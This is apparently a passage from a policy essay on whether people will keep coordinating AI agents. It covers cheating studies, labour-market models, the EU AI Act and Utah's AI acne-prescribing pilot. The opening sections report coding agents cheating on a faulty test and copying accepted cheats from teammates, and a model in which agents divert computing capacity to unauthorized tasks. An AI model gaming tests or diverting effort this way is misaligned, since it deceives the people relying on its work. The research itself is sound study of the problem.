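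Working alone, 7% of agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's earlier work. Among agents that saw that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result, 94% cheated too. The rate was 4% when the record contained only honest work.

Rejecting cheats didn't stop cheating from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw those cheats in the record went on to cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

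Warnings reduced cheating if they came early. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One honest agent's warning in the team chat cut the number to 12, and a second warning cut it to two. But once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

The results varied greatly between models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid mentions another study in which an older Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking may depend on the setting. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. How often cheating starts and spreads in a working company is unknown.

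The experiments do support one feature of human coordination, which is that the analyst's five tools share no record. If the search tool invents a source to satisfy a rule that every figure needs a citation, the drafting tool won't see the trick unless the analyst passes it on. But software could provide much of the same protection by hiding rejected work from other agents. In Vaid's largest teams, almost no agents cheated when the record was empty (none of 155 in teams of seven and two of 159 in teams of 256).

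### How much of Google's code still needs people

AI developers should be among the first firms to remove human coordinators, since they have the best models and compete fiercely. According to Decrypt, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of the code. The same month, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, described agents helping researchers build new models. In Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*, he says the company is "pretty far from the end state" of AI that improves itself.

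The 88% figure is good evidence that competition has not yet driven people out of software development, even where the pressure is strong. It is weaker evidence about integration work, because a one-line request counts as steering a change, just as a day spent reconciling the work of six agents does. About one change in eight already needed no steering from a person.

The figure may also soon be out of date. By late November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was attributing the recent leap in Google's models to AI's help in building its successors. Mathur (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, reports that he intends to keep human oversight because of concerns about losing control. According to the selection argument, competition won't let a company keep such a preference for long.

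### What happened on the trading floor

Financial exchanges faced a similar choice in the 1990s. At the London exchange LIFFE, traders bought and sold futures on German government bonds by shouting and signaling on a trading floor. (A future is a contract to trade something later at a price agreed now.) The Deutsche Terminbörse in Frankfurt offered a nearly identical contract on computer screens. LIFFE had most of the trading at the start of 1997 and almost none by the end of 1998. It then switched to screens and closed its last trading pits in 2000. Some floor traders moved to screens, and others left the business.

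This looks like sudden displacement between firms. LIFFE's trading floor lost its business to a competitor that didn't need a floor, and LIFFE automated only after that. But consultancies would probably not lose their clients so quickly. Traders want to be where other traders are, so once enough of them had moved to Frankfurt, the rest had to follow, whereas a bicycle maker gains nothing from using the same consultancy as everyone else. The Frankfurt exchange also charged lower fees, so electronic trading was not its only advantage.

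The screens replaced people at matching buyers with sellers, a task that resembles routing. People still decided what to trade, but programs later took over much of that too. Where the fastest trader wins, a firm can hardly put people back. Branwen observes that no high-speed trading firm can have many people in its decision process and stay profitable, so people struggle to find a fault before the losses mount.

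### Whether the market penalizes lost oversight

In August 2012, such a fault cost Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, about $440 million in 45 minutes when its new software sent a flood of unintended orders. The firm needed a rescue within days and merged with a competitor the next year.

The failure therefore brought a severe market penalty, but trading firms did not go back to having people approve each trade. They and the exchanges added automatic limits and "kill switches" that stop a faulty program. Penalties for failure give firms a reason to prevent it by the cheapest effective method, which may not involve a person.

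A penalty also influences only the firm that pays it. Suppose the €2 million disasters in the earlier example fall on the client. The orchestrator causes one disaster in every 500 reports and the analyst would catch half of them, which saves the client an average of €2,000 per report, well above the €600 that the analyst's work costs. But if the contract limits the consultancy's liability to €100,000, the analyst saves the consultancy only €100 per report. The consultancy will remove the analyst unless the client pays more for a report that a person has coordinated.

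The client should be willing to pay, since the other €1,900 of the benefit goes to the client, but it is hard to know what the money buys. A client who orders two reports a year will almost never see a disaster, and can't tell whether the analyst read the sales figures or just forwarded them. Even a consultancy that writes 100 reports a year would average one disaster every five years without the analyst and one every ten years with one, which is too few to tell whether the analyst helps.

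An insurer could learn much faster. If its customers write 100,000 reports a year, it should see about 200 disasters without analysts and 100 with them. It could then offer a discount to consultancies that keep their analysts. If a consultancy had to pay for the whole loss, the fair discount would be €2,000 per report, which is more than the analyst's €600. But an insurer would offer the same discount for software that caught as many errors. How insurers price human oversight of AI agents is still an open question.

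Insurance also works best when customers have their accidents at different times. If most consultancies use the same model, one flaw could lead to hundreds of claims in the same month. Gabor Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models a shared risk of this kind in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026).

In the model, each firm gives computing capacity to an AI agent, which divides it between useful work and an unauthorized task, such as passing a test without solving the problem. The agent values both the firm's profit and its own score on the unauthorized task. Market prices partly limit this diversion. If agents divert more capacity, demand for workers falls, and wages fall with it. Each remaining unit of useful AI work then earns more profit, which gives the agent more reason to do useful work.

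Diversion also makes a loss that hits every firm more likely, and this weakens the discipline. Suppose the loss would destroy half of all output, and its probability rises from 1% to 20%. The share of profit a firm can expect to keep then falls from 99.5% to 90%. The agent's reward for useful work also falls, but its reward for passing the test does not, so it diverts more. The economy can end up with either a little diversion or a lot, depending on what the agents expect.

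No firm takes full account of this risk, because its own agents add only slightly to a danger that everyone shares. Even making all firms spend more on verification doesn't always help in Pinter's model. As more AI capacity goes into useful work, wages rise, which makes that work less profitable and partly cancels the benefit. Moving some spending from AI capacity to verification can help more.

This argument is theoretical, and there is little evidence on how large the effects are. Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values, and their central estimates implied little diversion, but AI models' estimates of how often AI misbehaves are not strong evidence.

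Market penalties are therefore likely to keep human coordinators in place only in the few cases where the firm bears most of the damage itself, the damage is large, and the person catches errors that cheaper software would miss. Stricter liability would make the firm bear more of the damage, but it would not help the person catch those errors.

### When automation pays because others automate

The arrangement that survives competition may not be the more efficient one. *The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) shows how competition could remove people even though every firm would earn more by keeping them.

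The model covers local services. A firm can employ a full team that uses AI, or automate and keep a smaller team. The full team earns more from each customer because it can customize and check the work, but it needs more customers to cover its payroll. Those customers include other firms' employees, so each firm that automates shrinks the market for the rest.

Suppose a full team costs 10 and an automated firm's team costs 2. Before payroll, a firm with a full team earns 30% of the market's size and an automated firm earns 16%. The market's size is 60 if every firm keeps its full team. If every firm automates, each firm's payroll falls by 8 and people spend 6 less on local services, so the market shrinks to 54.

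| What the other firms do | Profit with a full team | Profit if automated |
|---|---|---|
| Keep full teams (market of 60) | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| Automate (market of 54) | 6.2 | 6.6 |

A firm earns the most by doing what the other firms do. It earns 8.0 if they all keep their teams, but only 6.6 if they all automate. Since firms reorganize at different times, the expectation that others will automate can be enough to start the shift to automation.

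Banerjee and Wang allow wages to fall as firms automate, which makes people cheaper to employ but leaves them with less to spend. Both outcomes remain possible if the lost spending has a larger effect than the lower wages. The result also requires that a full team earn more from each extra customer than an automated firm does. That advantage shrinks as AI gets better at working unattended, and beyond a certain point automating is more profitable whatever other firms do.

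The theory applies better to a town's law offices and design studios than to the consultancy that advises a bicycle maker about Poland, because few of the consultancy's clients depend on its analysts' spending.

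## What happens to jobs and pay when people coordinate AI

Firms that keep people as coordinators may still employ few of them or pay them badly. How well coordination works as a source of employment depends on how many coordinators firms need, what they earn, and who can get the job. Some of these can improve while others get worse. For example, a consultancy could cut its analysts from ten to four, double the pay of those who stay, and stop hiring beginners.

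### How many coordinators firms need

Tools that save analysts time reduce the number needed per report, but they also make reports cheaper, which attracts more clients. Which effect is larger depends on the *price elasticity of demand*, *e*, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. If *e* is 1, a 1% price cut raises sales by about 1%.

Let *h* be the human time per report, as a share of what it was before the tools arrived. If the price follows labor cost, it also falls to *h* times its old level, and sales change by a factor of *h*^(−*e*). Employment is the time per report multiplied by the number of reports:

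employment = *h* × *h*^(−*e*) = *h*^(1 − *e*)

Suppose the tools cut human time by 80%, so *h* is 0.2. Employment falls to 45% of its old level if *e* is 0.5, stays the same if *e* is 1, and rises to 224% if *e* is 1.5.

| Human time per report | Jobs, *e* = 0.5 | Jobs, *e* = 1 | Jobs, *e* = 1.5 | Jobs, *e* = 1.5, with some fixed costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 45% | 100% | 224% | 135% |
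| 5% | 22% | 100% | 447% | 91% |
| 1% | 10% | 100% | 1,000% | 28% |

The last column assumes that 10% of the original price paid for things like computing and rent, which don't get cheaper. Cheaper reports then create jobs for coordinators until the human time per report has fallen to about a fifth of its original level. After that, human time can keep falling but the price can't fall much further, so jobs disappear even though clients respond strongly to price.

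*The Last Ten Per Cent*, by the economist Joshua Gans, cites bank tellers as an example of automation and growing demand occurring together. After cash machines spread, each branch needed fewer tellers, but branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them. US teller employment held up for decades, then fell as customers moved to online banking.

Demand for a single consultancy's work is probably highly elastic, because the firm can take clients from rivals by cutting its price. Demand for the whole industry's work is less elastic, since new business has to come from companies that would otherwise not have bought a report. If one consultancy hires more analysts after adopting AI, that is therefore weak evidence that analysts as a group will keep their jobs.

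An 80% cut in human time is also far more than most workplaces have seen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the usual productivity gain in workplace experiments at 15% to 30%. By the formula, gains of that size would cut jobs by 7% to 12% if *e* is 0.5 and increase them by 7% to 14% if *e* is 1.5.

### Why pay can rise when tools do part of the job

In May 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) shows how this could raise pay. The title refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer used the accident to illustrate production in which one bad step can ruin the whole product.

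In the model, a job has *n* tasks, and their qualities multiply:

output = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

*How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an essay in Alex Imas's newsletter, works through a simple case. A person who spends *t* hours on a task does it with quality *a* × *t*. With *T* hours in total, the best plan is to divide them equally, so output is (*aT*/*n*)ⁿ. If machines take over *k* tasks and do each with quality *θ*, the person can spend more time on the rest:

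output = *θ*ᵏ × (*aT*/(*n* − *k*))^(*n* − *k*)

Suppose the cargo-bike analyst has ten hours for integration work and spends two on each of its five parts. The table shows what happens as software takes over the parts one by one, with output starting at 1.

| Parts automated | Hours for each remaining part | Output if software is as good as the analyst was | Output if software is half as good |
|---|---|---|---|
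| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 4.6 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 5 | 6.3 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 10 | 5.0 | 0.3 |
| 5 | none | 1.0 | 0.03 |

If software takes over routing and carrying context and does both as well as the analyst did, output rises to 4.6, entirely because the analyst has more time to divide the job, reconcile results and decide. Gans and Goldfarb call this the *focus* mechanism. Output would rise even if the software were only half as good as the analyst.

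The analyst is also hard to replace in the one remaining task, making the decision, because the analyst can now spend all ten hours on it. Giving the decision to the software too would cut output from 5 to 1, unless the software could decide as well as the analyst does in ten hours.

The model overstates the benefit because it assumes that doubling the time spent on a task doubles its quality. An analyst who needs two hours to decide whether to recommend Poland probably won't decide five times as well in ten. If quality grew only with the square root of time, software doing two parts would have to be at least 68% as good as the analyst to avoid lowering output, compared with 46% in the original model. An employer can also use the freed hours to produce more reports, rather than give each one more attention.

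Higher output raises the analyst's pay only if few other people can do the remaining tasks. Gans describes work by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson on this point. When automation removes the less expert tasks from a job, fewer people qualify for it, so pay can rise while employment falls. Removing the most expert tasks lets more people qualify, so pay can fall while employment rises.

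Pay for human coordinators could rise or fall, even if a consultancy keeps a person in the loop. If software takes over routing tasks and carrying context between tools, the job that remains is mostly judgment, and a good analyst becomes more expensive. If an AI orchestrator also reconciles the results and the analyst only approves the final report, the consultancy can hire someone cheaper.

Imas also points out in the essay that a firm gains little from automating one task out of 20 if it still has to employ someone for the other 19, while automating the last one saves a whole salary. A reader concluded in a comment on the essay that workers in such jobs may become more and more valuable and then suddenly lose that value, so a raise is a poor sign of long-term security.

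### Where pay settles if machines can do everything

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, studies an economy in which computers can do all valuable work and computing power grows without limit. For each kind of work,

work done = human labor + computing power / *α*

where *α* is the computing power needed to replace one unit of human labor. It may be enormous for some kinds of work, but it is never infinite.

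Restrepo calls work a *bottleneck* if, unless people or machines do more of it, the economy stops growing or the work's price rises without limit. He suggests energy, logistics, science and decision-making as likely examples. *Supplementary* work, which might include crafts, hospitality and customer support, is useful, but the economy can grow without more of it. By these definitions, most integration work is probably a bottleneck.

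In the model, machines eventually take over all bottleneck work. If people kept one essential task to themselves, machines would produce more and more of everything else while the supply of human work stayed fixed, so the value of an extra unit of the human task would keep rising. At some point the task would be worth automating, however much computing power that took. The scarce human coordinator in the two-input example was worth replacing for the same reason.

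From then on, a person's wage is at most the cost of the computing power that could replace them:

wage = *A* × *α*

Here *A* is what a unit of computing power could produce in its next-best use. If the computing power for an hour of the analyst's work costs €30, no firm will pay the analyst €40. The wage doesn't fall to zero, because the computing power the analyst saves is useful elsewhere. But it stops rising, while the economy keeps growing along with the supply of computing power. If all work is a bottleneck,

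labor's share of income = *P* / (*Q* + *P*)

where *Q* is the economy's computing power and *P* is the computing power needed to replace everyone's work. If *P* and *Q* are equal, workers receive half of all income. If *Q* then doubles every year for ten years, they receive about 0.1%.

By Restrepo's figures, this could be a long way off for labor as a whole. He cites estimates of at least 10¹⁶ operations per second for a human brain and about 10²¹ for all the world's AI chips in 2023. Matching eight billion brains would take 80,000 times as much computing power as those chips provide. But software doesn't have to imitate a brain to move a table of data from one tool to another, so coordinators could reach the limit much sooner than most workers.

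Restrepo's model and Gans and Goldfarb's O-ring model have largely the same implications for the transition. In both, automating the surrounding work can make the remaining human work more valuable, and Restrepo expects large temporary premiums for people whose tasks machines can't yet do. The models differ on what happens eventually because Gans and Goldfarb take the quality of the machines as given, so a person can keep a task that the machine does badly, while Restrepo assumes that enough computing power can match a person at anything. In his model, a skill loses its premium once machines can do every task it is useful for. Pay falls suddenly if the obstacle was a missing algorithm, and adjusts smoothly if it was a shortage of computing power.

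Even the temporary premium is uncertain for coordinators, who in *Organizing Intelligence* overtook specialists in pay but still earned much less than before AI.

Restrepo argues that workers as a group can't end up poorer than they were before any automation. If wages fell below that level, a group of workers could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, point out that today's economy is already partly automated, so this argument doesn't rule out a fall from today's wages. They also worry that the owners of AI could gain enough political power to keep workers from receiving what their work is worth. Restrepo acknowledges that his argument fails if a zone without AI has to compete for other scarce resources, such as land.

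Thompson and colleagues also doubt that the end will come quickly. Microprocessor performance per dollar improved by 48% a year between 1994 and 2004, but by only 8% a year between 2008 and 2013. The specialized chips that AI uses kept improving for longer, though they face the same physical limits. Some work may never move to machines because customers want a person to do it, as in sports. A client might want a person to give the advice to stay out of Poland, but probably wouldn't mind if software converted the złoty to euros.

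### Young workers in jobs exposed to AI

No statistical agency counts the people who coordinate AI tools. The closest evidence comes from studies that compare occupations by their *exposure* to AI, the share of their tasks that AI could do or speed up.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records from ADP, a large American payroll company, to follow 3.5 to 5 million workers a month at the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. It found no widespread job losses. Employment grew by about 6% overall and 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026.

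Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by 10% in the other three. This left it 19% lower in the exposed occupations than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. Base pay hardly changed, but the data leave out bonuses and stock, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

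The decline was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. In occupations where people mostly use it as a helper, employment was flat or rising, especially for older workers. This is encouraging for experienced coordinators, but the classification of occupations comes from conversations with Claude and doesn't show whether anyone was coordinating several tools.

The 19% figure is probably near the top of the plausible range. In a related comparison of the most and least exposed fifths, adjusting for how many workers have degrees cut the gap from 18 to 9 percentage points. In a national survey covering 2022 to 2024, the gap was only 2.2 points and could have been zero, compared with 13.2 points in the payroll data for the same years. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the whole decline.

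*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) compares firms instead of occupations. Using résumés and job advertisements from about 281,000 US firms, they identified 10,433 that had advertised for someone to build generative AI into the firm's work. Junior employment at these firms began to fall relative to other firms in early 2023 and was about 9% lower after six quarters. Slower hiring again explained most of the decline. Senior employment continued on its earlier path.

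The drop in junior hiring came suspiciously early, since few firms could have automated much junior work within months of ChatGPT's release. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for work they expected AI to take over. If those expectations were too optimistic, some of the jobs may come back.

### Remote work as a rival explanation

The jobs most exposed to AI are mostly ones people can do from home, and working from home makes beginners harder to supervise and train. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, tested the two explanations against each other using 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the US, the UK, Canada and Australia.

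Lambert and Schindler found that high exposure to AI and to remote work, considered separately, each predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they included both, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated this test as closely as they could on the payroll data and found that AI exposure still predicted a decline. They used workers' ages to identify juniors, while Lambert and Schindler used the position and work history on each résumé, so neither result settles the matter. Hosseini and Lichtinger's design is less vulnerable to this problem because it looks at what firms did. But according to *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026), remote work can build the abilities that help a firm adopt AI, so the two causes may be hard to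 separate even in that design.

The fall in hiring may also not be specific to junior workers. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) describes a study by Iscenko and Millet in which advertisements for junior and senior roles in occupations exposed to AI fell roughly in parallel from their peak in spring 2022. A general slowdown in hiring hurts young people most because they are looking for a first job.

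The European evidence is similarly mixed. Bertheau's *L'IA ne licencie pas (encore) les jeunes* (2026) reports that permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 in France have fallen by 28.3% in the most exposed occupations since late 2022 and by 7.5% in the least exposed. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) reports that the number of Germans aged 20 to 24 working full-time in highly exposed occupations fell by 14%, from about 279,000 to 239,000. But it also describes an analysis of all 27 EU countries by Eurofound, an EU agency, that found no disproportionate effect on the young. Between 2022 and 2025, the hiring rate fell from 17.9% to 15.9% for young people and from 10.2% to 8.9% for people aged 30 to 49, a slightly larger relative drop.

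*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in unemployment among new US graduates in summer 2026 compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. This is compatible with the payroll study, because graduates who miss out on a job exposed to AI can take another one. newmoney's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη ωθεί τη Γενιά Ζ προς τα τεχνικά επαγγέλματα* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, 42% of recent graduates were in jobs that didn't require a degree and 5.6% were unemployed.

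Together, the studies are good evidence that beginners in several countries are finding it harder to get into occupations exposed to AI. How much of this is due to AI is still unknown.

### Radiologists, managers and the quality of supervisory jobs

Radiology is the best-known example of a job that survived a prediction that it would disappear. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that medical schools should stop training radiologists. US regulators have since approved more than 870 AI tools for radiology, yet American residency programs offered a record number of radiology places in 2025. Imas's essay attributes this to the focus mechanism, in which AI handles routine images and doctors spend more time on difficult cases and on patients. But growing demand for scans and rules that require a doctor's signature would have the same effect, and we can't use the number of radiologists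 to distinguish between these explanations.

That number can also leave out new jobs. Gans describes a hospital that automates the reading of images and then has to decide who monitors the software. The hospital could add monitoring to the radiologist's job or create a separate specialist job. Gans's *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (2026) shows that AI can also change how firms divide work without automating any of it, by reducing the context that people lose when they hand work over. A coordinator could then take on work that several colleagues used to do.

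Managers are the existing occupation most like human coordinators, since they already divide work, assign it and reconcile the results. *Organizational Technology Ladders* finds that firms with more managerial capacity in 2022 were more likely to turn potential uses of AI into actual ones. This suggests that managers and AI complement each other, at least while a firm is introducing AI, but it doesn't show that firms then hire more managers. In the payroll data, employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the most exposed occupations grew by about 10%, but this group includes many people who don't manage anyone as well as many managers.

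The best source on what the work is like is *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026), which is based on interviews with managers, workers and technical staff at more than twenty large companies experimenting with generative AI in health care, finance, retail and manufacturing. Across these companies, people moved from carrying out tasks to supervising them. For example, some customer service representatives now oversee a chatbot's conversations instead of talking to customers themselves.

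Supervising machines can be a good or a bad job. Operators in nuclear power and aerospace have interesting, well-paid work, while people who watch over factory machines often earn less, and employers struggle to fill those jobs. Armstrong and Shah see the same range emerging with AI, from tedious checking of generated text to skilled troubleshooting. They found no consistent effect on the skills jobs require, and conclude that employers have a lot of choice. Their interviews cover the early stages of adoption, so they can't show whether competition will narrow that choice.

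Some of the companies were also automating part of the integration. Armstrong and Shah describe a "cafeteria problem", in which an employee has to consult experts from several fields and combine their advice. These companies used AI to predict the experts' advice from their past work. The employee still combines the answers, but needs to consult fewer colleagues.

### Who will learn to coordinate

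The analyst learned to ask about leased bikes by spending years finding figures and cleaning tables, which the tools now do. If beginners no longer do that work, fewer people may learn enough to coordinate the tools or check their results. The payroll study offers some support for this worry. Employment grew more slowly for young workers in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, and faster for experienced workers in occupations that rely on knowledge from practice. A coordinator needs knowledge from practice, and usually has to start in a junior job to get it.

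Lambert and Schindler's model shows why a firm might stop training people it will later need. They built it to study remote work, but it applies to AI too. In simplified form,

value of a junior = (*c* + *λ* × value of an experienced worker) / (*r* + *λ* + *δ*)

Here *c* is what the junior contributes in a year, minus pay and the cost of supervision. Juniors become experienced at a yearly rate *λ* and leave at a rate *δ*, and *r* is the interest rate.

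Suppose an experienced analyst is worth €100,000 to the consultancy, *λ* is 0.2, *δ* is 0.15 and *r* is 0.05. A junior who just covers their own cost (*c* = 0) is worth €20,000/0.4 = €50,000. If the tools take over the junior's work and *c* falls to −€20,000, the junior is worth nothing. If *c* stays at zero but the junior learns half as fast (*λ* = 0.1) because the tools do all the practice work, the junior is worth about €33,000.

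The consultancy also loses its investment in training when an analyst leaves for a competitor, which gets a trained analyst without paying for the training. Each firm can therefore benefit from hiring fewer juniors, even if the industry later runs short of experienced people.

The shortage would develop slowly. Suppose an industry has 1,000 experienced analysts, of whom 40 retire each year and are replaced by 40 newly trained juniors. If firms cut junior hiring by a quarter and training takes five years, the number of experienced analysts stays the same for five years and then falls by ten a year, leaving 900 after 15 years. If demand for coordinators has doubled by then, the shortage will be severe and will take at least another five years to fix. If AI orchestrators have taken over the coordination, few firms will notice. The training problem is therefore most serious if human coordinators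 stay necessary for a long time, as their supporters expect.

AI may also help beginners learn. Some companies in Armstrong and Shah's study used it to help novices work as if they had more experience, and Hosseini and Lichtinger note that in experiments the least experienced workers usually gain the most productivity from AI. But a novice who can produce a good market estimate with a tool may not be able to recognize a bad one, and experience made a large difference in how well radiologists handled wrong suggestions.

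There is little sign so far that juniors are moving up to more demanding work. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that firms that adopted AI dropped AI-exposed tasks from their advertisements for junior jobs, but did not measurably replace them with tasks that used to belong to senior staff. Promotions increased only slightly. A PwC study cited by Newmoney seems to conflict with this. It found that entry-level advertisements in exposed fields are seven times as likely as in 2019 to ask for skills such as leadership and strategic thinking. But the increase may have started from a very low level, and an employer that asks beginners for such skills isn't necessarily offering to teach them.

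Newcomers may bear the burden of adjustment even if firms have no preference for older workers. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026), a study of software engineers in South Korea, reports the Bank of Korea's explanation that firms find it hard to cut current employees' pay, so they save money by hiring fewer new ones.

Protecting senior jobs can make this worse. Gans finds that keeping a top job's tasks intact can save that job while eliminating the less expert role that used to do the automated part. For example, if a consultancy promises that an experienced analyst will always coordinate the tools, it protects the analyst but has no reason to keep the junior who used to clean the data.

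## Laws and designs that keep people in the coordinating role

A consultancy that keeps its analyst by choice can drop the analyst when a cheaper rival appears. A law can require the consultancy and its rivals to keep a person in the role. Better tools can also help, by making the analyst so productive, or the checking so cheap, that removing the person saves little money.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

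Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, covers human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The text in INNOQ's *Article 14* requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice malfunctions, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* adds that the organization using the system must give overseers training, authority and support. When a system identifies someone biometrically, two people must confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

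The high-risk category includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 14 was due to apply to these uses from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that July postponed this to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028 for AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws.

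Even after those dates, Article 14 will do little to keep the analyst with five tools in the coordinating role. A market report on cargo bikes is not a high-risk use, so the consultancy could hand the whole job to an AI orchestrator. A recruitment agency that ranks job applicants with AI will have to comply, but Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each ranking or to carry results between tools. An orchestrator might satisfy the article if it had a stop button and a trained person monitored it.

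Article 6 of the Act may help human coordinators more. It exempts some systems in these sensitive areas if they only perform a narrow procedural task or prepare material for an assessment, unless they profile individuals. A firm that uses several narrow tools and leaves the assessment to an employee could therefore avoid obligations that a firm using an AI orchestrator would face.

### Decisions reserved for people

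Several US states now reserve some health care decisions for people. *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026) reviews the laws passed in early 2026. Many concern *prior authorization*, in which an insurer decides before a treatment whether to pay for it. In Washington, only a licensed or qualified health professional may deny a request. Georgia lets AI take part in these decisions, but from January 2027 a licensed provider must review and approve every denial. Maine lets therapists use AI for administration but not to make treatment decisions.

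The insurance laws restrict denials and mostly leave approvals alone. If an insurer receives 1,000 requests a day and its software approves 850, people have to review only the other 150. That protects patients where a mistake hurts them most, but it leaves people only a small part of the work. The laws also let software collect the medical records and reconcile them before the professional sees the case.

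Professional licensing reserves a whole occupation for people. In April 2026, Delaware passed a law that bars nonhuman entities from being licensed as doctors, physician assistants or nurses. A license also gives its holder a personal reason to be careful, because a regulator can take it away. But legislatures can open licensed work to AI. MobiHealthNews' *Proposed legislation paves the way for AI to prescribe drugs* describes a 2025 bill in Congress that would let AI qualify as a prescriber where a state authorizes it. ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act*, a draft for state legislators to copy, would recognize autonomous AI services as a type of health care provider.

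Liability gives people a reason to review an AI's output, though it may also push them to agree with it. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes an experiment in which 652 adults read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed and faced a malpractice claim. The share who sided with the patient was 56.3% when the case involved no AI and 72.9% when an AI had flagged the bleed. It fell to 48.8% when participants learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. A radiologist who expects jurors to react this way has a reason to accept a doubtful flag, since overruling a correct one looks bad in court.

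In a second experiment, about 75% of participants sided against a radiologist who read the scan only after seeing the AI's flag, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. If real juries respond similarly, a hospital can reduce its legal risk by having radiologists read each scan before seeing the AI's result. However, the participants judged written cases, while real trials include expert witnesses and much longer arguments.

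### How Utah plans to withdraw the doctor

In October 2026, the company Nolla Health began offering acne prescriptions in Utah through an app. The app scores the patient's acne from photographs, compares the score with their medical history, chooses one of eight creams or gels and sends the prescription to a pharmacy. The state waived for the app its rule that only a licensed prescriber can issue prescriptions. It is testing an arrangement in which doctors gradually do less as the app proves reliable, rather than requiring their involvement permanently.

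HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) gives the number of patients at each stage, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the reviews.

| Patients | What physicians do | Physician reviews per prescription |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Two physicians approve each prescription before the pharmacy receives it | 2 |
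| Next 400 | A physician reviews every prescription afterward, once a week | 1 |
| All later patients | A physician reviews a sample of at least 10% once a month | 0.1 or more |

To advance, Nolla needs the state's approval and at least 95% agreement between the app and the physicians. The app must also have missed no *hard stops*, which are cases it should have refused or passed to a doctor, such as a pregnant patient. After a severe reaction or a critical failure, the company must tell regulators within 24 hours, and physicians go back to reviewing everything.

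These conditions are clearer than most promises of human oversight, but the first stage is a weak test of rare errors. Suppose the state measures agreement on 100 prescriptions. An app that physicians agree with only 90% of the time has about a 6% chance of passing, so the test detects general disagreement fairly well. But if five of the 100 patients should trigger a hard stop, an app that misses 20% of hard stops has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of catching all five and passing. Physicians who see the app's choice before making their own may also agree too readily.

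The last stage can find a recurring fault, though only after patients have used the wrong medicine. If the app writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and ten are wrong, a 10% sample has about a 65% chance of including at least one of them. Luis Wenus, Nolla's chief executive, points out that these creams mostly cause redness, dryness or peeling. This is a reasonable defense of reviewing acne prescriptions late, but it is much weaker for drugs that can do serious harm within a month.

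The return to full review also depends on doctors being available. At 1,000 prescriptions a month, doctors would suddenly have to review at least 1,000 instead of about 100. Unless Nolla pays doctors to be on call, it would have to turn patients away until it found enough of them to do the reviews.

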